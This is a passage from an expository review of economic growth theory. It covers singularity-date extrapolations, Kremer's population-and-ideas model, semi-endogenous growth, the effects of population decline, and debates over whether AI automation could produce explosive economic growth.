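The logistic forecast was therefore closer, but the result depends on what Modis counts. His 2026 entry for AI also includes social media. In 2012 he used Facebook as an example of something that seems important only because it is recent, and said there was no obvious candidate for a new milestone. If he had given social media its own, earlier date, the exponential forecast would have looked better.

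Modis's latest data don't show a slowdown either. The last four gaps between milestones on his 2026 list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and the most recent is the shortest. The gaps have shrunk more slowly than in Korotayev's formula, where each gap is half the one before, and this is evidence against a singularity in the 2020s. On Korotayev's curve, four milestones as important as the Internet should have followed it by now, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts one. Modis fitted his new curve to the first 13 milestones, and it peaks between the 13th and the 14th, so none of the data come from the falling side. The curve predicts another milestone around 2050, after a gap of about 27 years, and longer gaps only after that.

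*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) counts notable AI systems instead of choosing a few great milestones. It fits several logistic curves to the totals up to 2023 and finds that the current wave would grow fastest around 2024 and fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. Here too, the predicted peak comes just after the data end. A count of systems also gives no extra weight to more capable ones, so it could level off while capabilities keep improving.

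### What Korotayev expects

Korotayev interprets the singularity around 2029 as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of technological change slows over the long term. He does not expect change to become thousands of times faster. He thinks it has begun to slow, just as world population left its hyperbolic growth curve decades before the predicted singularity. Panov also studied the slowdown of scientific and technological growth after calculating a singularity date of 2004.

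An inflection is a reasonable guess about what happens when the pace of change stops following a hyperbola, but Korotayev's equation does not imply one. The two lists he used end in the 1990s, so they cannot show whether change has slowed since then. His case for a slowdown therefore depends on other evidence, mainly statistics on population, economic growth and innovation.

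## Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

The usual explanation for past acceleration is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. Worldwide, the last step stopped holding in the twentieth century, when birth rates fell as incomes rose. Economists still disagree about how strong the loop was before then, and about why incomes in the most technologically advanced countries have grown so steadily since.

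### Why ideas differ from machines

The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with a computer and a spreadsheet program. A computer makes one worker more productive, so equipping a million workers takes a million computers. But someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once, and then a million workers can use it at the same time.

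Nonrival ideas lead to increasing returns to scale. A company can double a factory's output by building an identical factory on identical land, with the same number of machines and workers, without inventing the product again. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles.

Everyone can use every idea, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per worker. A population twice as large, with equally inventive people, produces twice as many ideas for everyone to use.

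### Kremer's model

Kremer combined this property of ideas with a Malthusian economy, in which extra output leads to more people and income stays near subsistence. His simplest model has three parts. The first is an equation for output when the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A · L^a

Output is Y = A · L^a, where A is the level of technology and L is the population. The exponent a is less than 1 because each extra worker has less land to use and adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/L, or A · L^(a−1), which falls as the population grows at a given level of technology.

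The second part is the Malthusian assumption. When an invention raises income above the subsistence level m, the population grows until income is back at m. Setting income equal to m and solving for the population gives

L = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

The population's growth rate is 1/(1−a) times the growth rate of technology. If landowners receive a third of output, a is 2/3 and the exponent, 1/(1−a), is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

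Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then g · L, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the parts together gives

growth rate of L = (g/(1−a)) · L

When the population doubles, there are twice as many potential inventors, so the growth rates of technology and population both double. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of 1.

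The model applies to the world rather than to single countries because inventions spread. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from everywhere. He also accepts that poverty may make people less inventive, so a crowded country could produce fewer ideas in total. But if land receives a third of output, this happens only when each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The problem also disappears over the very long run in his model, because income stays at subsistence while the population grows.

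### When ideas become harder to find

Two complications weaken the loop. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A more general equation, which Kremer adapted from Jones's early work, allows for both:

growth rate of A = g · L^λ · A^(−β)

If λ is below 1, the rate of discovery less than doubles when the number of people searching doubles. If β is above 0, the same number of people produce smaller percentage improvements as technology advances.

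In the Malthusian economy, A is proportional to L^(1−a), so A^(−β) is proportional to L^(−β(1−a)). Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of technology, and therefore of population, proportional to L^(λ−β(1−a)). The scale exponent is

B = λ − β(1−a)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β(1−a), which can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a is 2/3. When technology doubles, each person's contribution to its growth rate halves, but the population has grown eightfold, so technology grows four times as fast as before.

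Growth might also have sped up because each invention made the next one easier, and not because population grew. In the formula, this means a λ of 0 and a negative β. To match the historical record with a at 2/3, β would have to be about −3. Kremer rejects this because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth rate did not rise anywhere near the eightfold that a β of −3 implies. He also finds it implausible that the effect was strong for millennia and then faded, because research has become more systematic, which should make it easier for one discovery to lead to another.

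### A test on isolated regions

Since the world as a whole provides only one historical series, Kremer also looked for regions that had developed independently. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

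The table compares population densities around 1500 with the model's predictions. Kremer set the strength of the feedback to make the model match the Old World, so only the other three rows test the model.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
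| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas were behind the Old World but had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's technologies, such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, the population died out around 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If size had no effect, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

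Those odds assume that if population didn't matter, every order would be equally likely. But the regions differed in other ways that could have produced the same ranking. People had lived in the Old World for much longer, for example, and it had more large animals suitable for farming. Kremer's Old World also includes sub-Saharan Africa, although there was very little contact across the Sahara.

The predicted densities are a harder test. The model predicts a density for the Americas in 1500 that is less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate. It also requires a feedback about six times as strong as the one he estimated from world population. Starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2, which is still too low. The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are better, but they provide little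 evidence about acceleration because the model predicts almost no change there over 11,500 years.

The ranking is reasonable evidence that small, isolated populations develop technology slowly. It does not show that growth was proportional to population, or give a reliable value for B.

### Garfinkel's criticisms of the model

Garfinkel makes two criticisms of Kremer's model in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* One is that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters comes from newer data. The formula for B shows how this can happen.

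The best-known recent estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of research effort with the improvements it produced. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gives a β of about 3 if there is no duplication (λ = 1) and about 2 if λ is 3/4.

Land's share of income also matters, and Kremer called one third a generous estimate of it. If people can also build up capital, such as tools and buildings, land's share replaces 1−a in the formula, and he suggested one tenth for illustration. The table shows B for each combination.

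| Assumption about ideas | B if land receives a third of income | B if land receives a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No harder to find (λ = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds the same absolute amount (λ = 1, β = 1) | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Modern estimate, no duplication (λ = 1, β = 3) | 0 | 0.7 |
| Modern estimate, some duplication (λ = 0.75, β = 2) | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The modern estimates turn Kremer's hyperbola into exponential or nearly exponential growth if land's share is the larger value, but growth is clearly hyperbolic if it is the smaller one. Roodman reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which output can increase technology, capital, population and education, while a tenth of income goes to a fixed stock of natural resources. In that model, constant output is unstable as long as β is below 10, and he estimates β at 4 from US data.

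Garfinkel is therefore right that the choice of estimate can remove the hyperbola, but not every estimate does. It is also doubtful that a β measured in twentieth-century laboratories applies to early farmers. Theory offers reasons why growth might have accelerated, but it can't make up for the poor population data.

He also thinks the model probably exaggerates how much of premodern growth came from innovation, though he bases this on what he calls "some shallow reading" about the history of agriculture. Kremer's model holds land fixed and income at subsistence, so population can grow only when someone invents something. Real populations could also grow by clearing forests, settling new territory or adopting crops from elsewhere. Kremer suggests that settling new land may explain why population grew faster before 200 BCE than his equation implies. Growth of this kind does not depend on the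 number of inventors, and it ends when the land runs out.

### How the loop broke

In the simplest version of the model, population responds instantly to new technology. But people can have only so many children, so Kremer added a limit on how fast the population can grow.

At first this makes little difference, because technology improves so slowly that population can keep up. As the number of inventors grows, technology improves faster and population starts to lag behind, so income rises above subsistence. For a while, higher income means more surviving children, so population growth speeds up as well. But above a certain income, parents start to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition.

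Economists have proposed several reasons why birth rates fell. When wages rise, especially for women, parents give up more income to spend time on childcare. Better technology also increases the demand for educated workers, so parents may choose to have fewer children and spend more on each. In Kremer's model, unlike in the 1960 doomsday equation, accelerating growth ends the Malthusian economy by making people richer.

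World population growth fell from its 1968 peak of about 2.1% a year as women had fewer children. Roodman reports that the average number of births per woman dropped from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The average is now about 2.3, according to a summary of United Nations figures by the research institute IISD, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable.

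The effect on technology follows from the same equation as before. Suppose the population now grows at a rate n that no longer depends on output. For technology to grow at a constant rate, L^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant, so L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. This requires

growth rate of A = λ · n/β

Growth is then exponential in the long run, at a rate set by population growth. If population stops growing, technology keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. Jones developed this account, which is called semi-endogenous growth theory because research drives growth within the model but population growth comes from outside it.

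The world's population has nearly tripled since 1960. If ideas were not getting harder to find, the theory would predict a large rise in productivity growth. US productivity growth has instead been stable or falling.

### Steady growth from more and more researchers

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, by Roodman's figures. Jones puts the rate at around 2% for the past 150 years. He attributes this to research effort growing fast enough to make up for the falling productivity of each researcher.

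Computer chips are the clearest example. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by 6% or 7% a year to sustain growth of about 35% a year in chip density. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.2. The same method gives values of around 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, where research productivity has fallen much faster relative to the gains.

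Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why we should expect each researcher to produce constant percentage growth. This is a fair question for chips, because transistor counts have risen so much more than research effort that each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. But the objection fails for the economy as a whole, where β is estimated at about 3. When β is above 1, even a fixed absolute gain in productivity takes more researchers than it used to. This is consistent with Philippon's finding that productivity rises by about the same amount each year, since many more researchers now produce each year's gain.

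The measurement of research effort is a bigger weakness. Jones notes that official figures usually omit the work of starting a new firm, and that most of the research they count is in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers. If a larger share of invention was informal in the 1930s than today, true research effort has grown less than measured effort, and β is lower.

Jones also made a rough estimate of what contributed to growth in US income per person since the 1950s.

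| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it can't continue indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | The gains end once nothing is misused |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
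| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only while population grows |

Only the last source can support growth in the long run, and it accounts for less than a fifth of the total. Gains in education have already slowed. Americans' average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s. The 0.3 points for better use of talent come mainly from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones calls that figure very uncertain. He also had to assume how strong increasing returns are to separate the effect of population growth from that of a rising research share.

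If the estimate is roughly right, the long-run growth rate of US income is closer to 0.3% a year than 2%. In theory, it is less clear how quickly growth would fall. If technology is growing at 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, half of the slowdown takes 14 years when β is 3, but about 200 years when β is 0.2.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Jones's table implies that 2% growth came from several temporary sources that happened to add up to a nearly constant total. Roodman thinks economists should find this more puzzling than they do. Increasing returns easily explain acceleration, but no equally simple theory explains why income at the technological frontier has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries.

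His own models tend to explode or collapse instead, which he illustrated by running one of them twice from nearly identical starting values. Population began at 1 in both runs, and every other input began at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. Neither economy settled into steady growth. The one with slightly more of these inputs grew slowly for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the other never escaped poverty. The date is not significant, because he chose the starting values to produce it.

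In growth models, steady growth generally requires an input that grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, and Jones thinks population is the natural candidate. People, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so exponential population growth needs no special assumption. Roodman calls this sensible but points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed.

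Semi-endogenous theory explains how growth could continue while US population growth fell. Ideas cross borders, so the number of researchers in the world matters more than the number of Americans, and the share of people doing research has risen. The theory doesn't explain why the growth rate stayed so constant.

Neither account implies that 2% growth will last. Jones expects growth to slow unless something replaces the temporary sources, while Roodman thinks it could also accelerate again. Falling research productivity does not show which of them is right, because growth can accelerate even with β well above 0 if extra output produces enough extra researchers. Since the demographic transition, extra output no longer adds researchers by increasing the population, but it could add them again in the form of AI systems that do research.

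### If the population shrinks

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection shows only a small decline after the peak, to 10.2 billion by 2100. A larger fall could follow. If women had 1.5 children on average and a generation lasted 30 years, the population would eventually shrink by about 1% a year.

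Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what this would do to living standards. He assumed that population falls at a constant rate η and that everyone has some chance of producing ideas. If technology is growing at a rate g when the decline begins, and income is proportional to technology, income per person approaches a plateau:

final income/current income = (1 + β · g/(λ · η))^(1/β)

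The plateau occurs because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, people will live as many years in total from now on as a population of today's size would live in 100 years. Ideas are also getting harder to find, so the same amount of research will achieve less than it would today.

With g and η both at 1%, the modern estimates of β and λ imply that income would level off at about 1.6 to 1.9 times its current level. If ideas were not getting harder to find, it would level off at 2.7 times. With a slower decline of 0.5% a year, income levels off at 1.9 to 2.5 times its current level, and technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway there.

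With a constant population, income would keep growing, but the growth might be hard to distinguish from a plateau for a long time. With a β of 3 and technology initially growing at 1% a year, income would be about 60% higher after a century and only about three times as high after a thousand years.

Jones also considered a version in which families choose how many children to have. Parents ignore the benefit of their children's ideas to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Policies that encourage larger families can restore growth, but in his example they must start before productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year. By then, so much knowledge exists for each person that the ideas from extra children add little, and even the best policy leads to a shrinking population. The threshold depends on how he models parents' preferences.

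Several things might avoid or delay the plateau, and Jones discusses most of them. A shrinking population has more machines and buildings per person, but this keeps raising income only if the population falls faster than capital wears out. Population might fall by 1% a year, whereas capital typically depreciates by at least 3% to 5%. Better education also helps, but if every generation spends the same number of years in school, it raises ability without making it grow forever. Researchers would keep improving exponentially only if each generation learned proportionally more per year of school than the last, and there is little evidence of that.

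More people could also become researchers. Many talented people in China and India have never had the chance, and women are still underrepresented among inventors. It could help if people keep moving to cities, where they may invent more. These changes could matter for decades, but the number of people available limits each of them.

A recovery in births would make a more lasting difference. Birth rates might rise as women's status improves, or groups with large families might become the majority. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year while everyone else declines by 1%. The group would outnumber the rest after about 230 years if its children stayed in it and kept having large families. Much longer lives could also let the population grow despite low birth rates, and AI could produce ideas without more people. Jones therefore presents the plateau as a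 neglected possibility rather than a forecast.

The outcome could be worse, because his model assumes that people never lose knowledge. If knowledge instead decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would eventually become poorer. Archaeologists have found that the isolated Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability.

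## How AI could make the whole economy's growth accelerate again

Charles Jones's plateau results from a shortage of people. If AI systems and robots could do the work that people do, a growing economy could build more of them, and growth might accelerate again. Whether growth would become explosive depends on how much of the work machines can take over and how much the remaining work limits the rest of the economy.

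### Labour that investment can multiply

Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can increase its stock by investing output. Machines and buildings are accumulable, and so is technology, because research spending improves it. Labour is the main exception, because a country can spend more on educating its workers but cannot produce millions of extra adults within a year.

This limits how much investment can raise output. In the standard model, where capital receives about a third of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because there are too few people to run the new machines.

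Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines. Output is then proportional to the stock of capital:

Y = A · K

Here K is the stock of capital, which includes computers and robots, and A is how much each unit of it produces in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = s · A − δ

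If an economy saves 25% of its output, A is 1/3 and capital depreciates by 5% a year, output grows by 3.3% a year, close to the world economy's growth rate in recent decades. If A doubles to 2/3, growth rises to 11.7% and the economy doubles every six years instead of every 21. Growth of 30% would need an A of 1.4, or 0.7 if the economy saved half its output.

A one-off doubling of productivity permanently raises the growth rate in this economy, whereas in today's economy it makes people richer but growth eventually returns to its old rate. If productivity (A) then stays constant, growth is fast but exponential. If A rises by a fixed percentage each year, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and growth comes close to the double-exponential curve, which has no singularity. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if a larger economy also improves its technology faster.

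That last condition is harder to meet when ideas get harder to find and some inputs, such as land, stay fixed. Suppose output is A · K^a, where a is below 1 because of the fixed inputs, and research receives a constant share of output. As long as the stock of machines keeps up with output, the algebra is the same as in Kremer's loop with machines in place of people, and so is the scale exponent:

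B = λ − β(1−a)

With the modern estimates of λ = 1 and β = 3, growth accelerates if a is above about 2/3. Judging by capital's share of income, a is only about 1/3 today, so machines and technology cannot accelerate growth without more people. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, so if machines replaced all labour, a would rise to about 0.95 and B would be about 0.85.

Growth could rise a great deal even without this feedback from output to ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of economists' models, shows that when technology improves at a steady rate, long-run output growth is that rate divided by 1−a. If technology improves by 1% a year, replacing labour with machines raises output growth from 1.5% to 20%.

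They find that automating research alone does much less. If people still had to do the production work, the modern estimates imply that long-run growth in technology would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With a constant population, this growth could surge at first but would still fade towards zero. The argument for explosive growth therefore depends heavily on robots, or on research AI inventing them.

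### The first full assessments

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, was the first to set out the argument in full. His colleague at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would raise world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave good reasons to dismiss such a forecast.

The economists in the best survey Davidson could find expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and each was 90% sure that the average growth rate would be below 5%. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible. According to a later account, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

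That account comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which weighs three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. The two researchers, from Epoch AI, judged each objection unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the overall chance at about even if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century, because the objections add up and economic models have never been tested under such conditions. They considered any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They based these probabilities on judgment rather than calculating them from a model.

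One of their calculations asks how cheap AI workers would have to be for the economy to grow by 30% a year with no new technology at all. The economy in this model invests partly in AI workers and partly in other capital, and the condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output saved. To estimate the cost, they took a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain and worked out how much hardware would be needed to match it. The answer was about $15,000 per worker, which requires a saving rate of 20%, an ordinary rate for a Western country.

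The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the brain. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and a complete industrial robot system cost around $100,000. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of computation 16-fold in a decade. The calculation is therefore weak evidence on whether AI workers were cheap enough in 2023, but it gives some reason to expect that they will become so.

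Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects these pieces in a simulation. Investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The simulation includes costs of expanding quickly and an optional fixed input such as land. Users choose the settings, so it shows what follows from different assumptions rather than a single forecast. It leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI and treats the list of tasks as fixed.

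### What the argument needs from history

Davidson argued that growth sped up for millennia because more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. He argued that a similar loop with AI in place of people should speed growth up again. He also argued that because growth rates have risen greatly before, even people who are unsure why should not rule out another rise.

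The case for explosive growth depends on neither point. The calculations above use saving rates, income shares and research estimates from modern economies, so they would be the same whether the world had 170 million people in year 1 or 400 million. A critic who rejects Roodman's hyperbola still has to explain why an economy that can manufacture its own workers would not grow faster. Nor can the hyperbola show when explosive growth would begin, because that depends on when machines can replace labour, which ancient population data cannot tell us.

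The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to the claim that growth might rise tenfold because it had done so before, from 0.3% to 3%. The ratio depends on the starting rate, so if growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. He thought it safer to say that growth has risen by about three percentage points, which is no precedent for the 27-point rise from 3% to 30%.

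Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient figures. But he imagined two economists in 1600 debating whether growth could ever reach 3%. One could have argued that it couldn't, because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, and that conclusion would have been wrong. The example is a good reply to anyone who dismisses 30% growth as unprecedented, though it does not show that such growth is likely.

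### Weak links

Suppose a company needs an hour to design each product and an hour to assemble it. If AI makes design instant, the company can make twice as many products, but further improvements in design will not help. Assembly is then a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people switch between tasks when relative prices change. If the elasticity is one half, a 10% fall in a task's relative price makes people use only about 5% more of it relative to other tasks, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. Tasks are complements whenever the elasticity is below 1.

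Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens when some tasks become infinitely productive and everything else stays the same:

new output/old output = (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here c is the share of total costs that went on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is one half, making tasks worth half of all costs infinitely productive only doubles output. The table shows the multiple for other cases.

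| Share of costs that becomes infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% (cognitive work, if it is half of labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

An economy growing 30% a year doubles in less than three years and grows a hundredfold in about 17.5 years. So a doubling of output, even if it all came at once, would not sustain explosive growth for long, but a hundredfold increase could sustain it for a generation.

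The software row covers only the tasks that software does now, so it leaves out any work that cheap software might take over from people. The cognitive row is a fairer test of advanced AI, but even there the gain is small if the elasticity is 0.3.

Benjamin Jones made the same objection to Davidson with examples. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such progress now adds little to total output, because food has become so cheap that farming has fallen from about half of the US economy to a couple of percent. Computing is a starker case. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while US growth has stayed near 2%.

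He also doubted that more machines could always produce more of what people want. Faster travel, for example, needs a new invention, because a larger fleet of self-driving cars does not shorten a journey and may lengthen it by adding to traffic.

Davidson replied that output could grow a great deal before such limits would matter. Some people already consume goods and services worth more than $1 million a year, while the world average is about $10,000. If AI allowed everyone to consume that much within 18 years, output would grow by about 30% a year without any new kinds of product. Benjamin Jones answered that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix these. Davidson thought that a shortage of skills was another reason, and that AI could supply those skills.

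They also disagreed about the effect of making half of all tasks infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones calculated that it would raise income by only 50%, and Davidson that it would quadruple output. Different values for the elasticity can account for the whole difference. Davidson used two thirds, while a gain of 50% corresponds to about 0.37 in the formula above.

With an elasticity of one half and 90% of tasks automated, Erdil and Besiroglu find a hundredfold increase, rather than the tenfold increase in the table, because they assume that all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining 10%. Some would surely move, but a programmer cannot quickly become an electrician, and much equipment has only one use.

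They take their elasticities from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which give a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks and point out that the two measures differ. When wages rise, firms can hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are. The higher range therefore probably understates how much weak links limit growth. Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks precisely, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from 2.7 times to ten times.

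### Why past automation did not accelerate growth

People have been automating work for more than 150 years, while growth in rich countries has stayed roughly constant. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that explains how both can be true. Each time machines take over a task, workers move to the remaining tasks, so the economy produces more of what was limiting its output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, capital is plentiful and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows by 2% a year indefinitely.

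Growth accelerates if machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year, rather than 1% of the remaining ones. Output then quadruples during the first 50 years, which is growth of only 2.8% a year. But it quadruples again in the single year when the remaining share falls from 2% to 1%, because that removes half of the remaining weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this pattern when they argue that full automation would almost certainly bring explosive growth at some point, even if automation came slowly.

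So far, machines seem to have taken over a roughly constant share of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period. If that continued, people would always have some tasks left.

These estimates are weak, though. The two economists had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool judge which tasks machines had taken over in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their forecasts depend on their finding that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, but that figure drops to 0.1 when they halve ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation.

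### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

For those forecasts, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. They consider three cases: machines eventually do every task, people always have to do a few percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

They then run the model at two speeds. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. The three possibilities for the last tasks give almost identical paths for the next 75 years. Only after that do the paths separate. Full automation then leads to explosive growth, while permanent human tasks pull growth down to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

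If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. About a month later, Charles Jones's slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), showed a revised version of this scenario in which growth reaches 13%. The date of the singularity should therefore not be taken seriously, but the comparison between the two speeds is informative. Weak links can delay a growth explosion by decades, but in this model only tasks that machines never take over can prevent one.

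Critics have mostly disputed the speed. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that the elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and that the main question is when robots will match people at general physical work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they expect people to keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

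The logic of this reply is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's own model is consistent with it. The 2030 date has less support because it assumes that AI's rapid gains on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect automation to approach 100% even when tasks are complements, because using machines produces data that improves them. But the last tasks could still take a very long time to automate.

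### Low estimates for the next decade

Economists who study the near future have produced much lower figures. The best-known estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Jones and Tonetti report its result as a gain in total factor productivity of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, or under 1% in total. Also in 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

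Neither estimate tests the argument for explosive growth, because neither covers AI that can replace most labour. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low estimates cover only recent models such as GPT-4, not future ones. AI has since improved greatly. Charles Jones notes in his slides that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, outperformed every human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. Acemoglu's figure is therefore out of date as a forecast for AI in general, though it may still be a fair estimate of what the models of 2024 could have added.

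O'Neill and colleagues think forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task and most economists do not. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) puts more weight on weak links. Jones and Tonetti's results support the weak-links explanation, since their model can show little change for decades even when they assume full automation.

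### Delays, caps and outright prevention

Several other things could hold back an economy that had the technology to automate most work. Some would only delay the acceleration, while others would limit how far it could go.

Research often has to wait for physical experiments. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI that needs a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories. Trammell and Korinek represent this as a maximum rate at which technology can improve, however many researchers work on it. This limit would rule out a singularity, but it would not keep growth at 3%. If machines did all the production and technology improved at the maximum rate, output growth would keep rising, or would settle at a high level if land was scarce.

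Demand for human services is another cap. People may always want human nannies, priests and athletes, even if machines could do the same work. Suppose such services make up a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only one third. Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating the rest would still raise output eightfold. This assumes that all the workers freed by automation can move into human services. Without that move, output would only double. An eightfold rise would allow about eight years of 30% growth if it came quickly. Growth at that rate could last longer only if human services were a smaller part of the economy or people were more willing to replace them with other things.

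Unreliable AI would have a similar effect. If people could not trust AI systems to make important decisions, they would keep making those decisions themselves, and human judgment would become a weak link. This cap would rise as the systems became more reliable.

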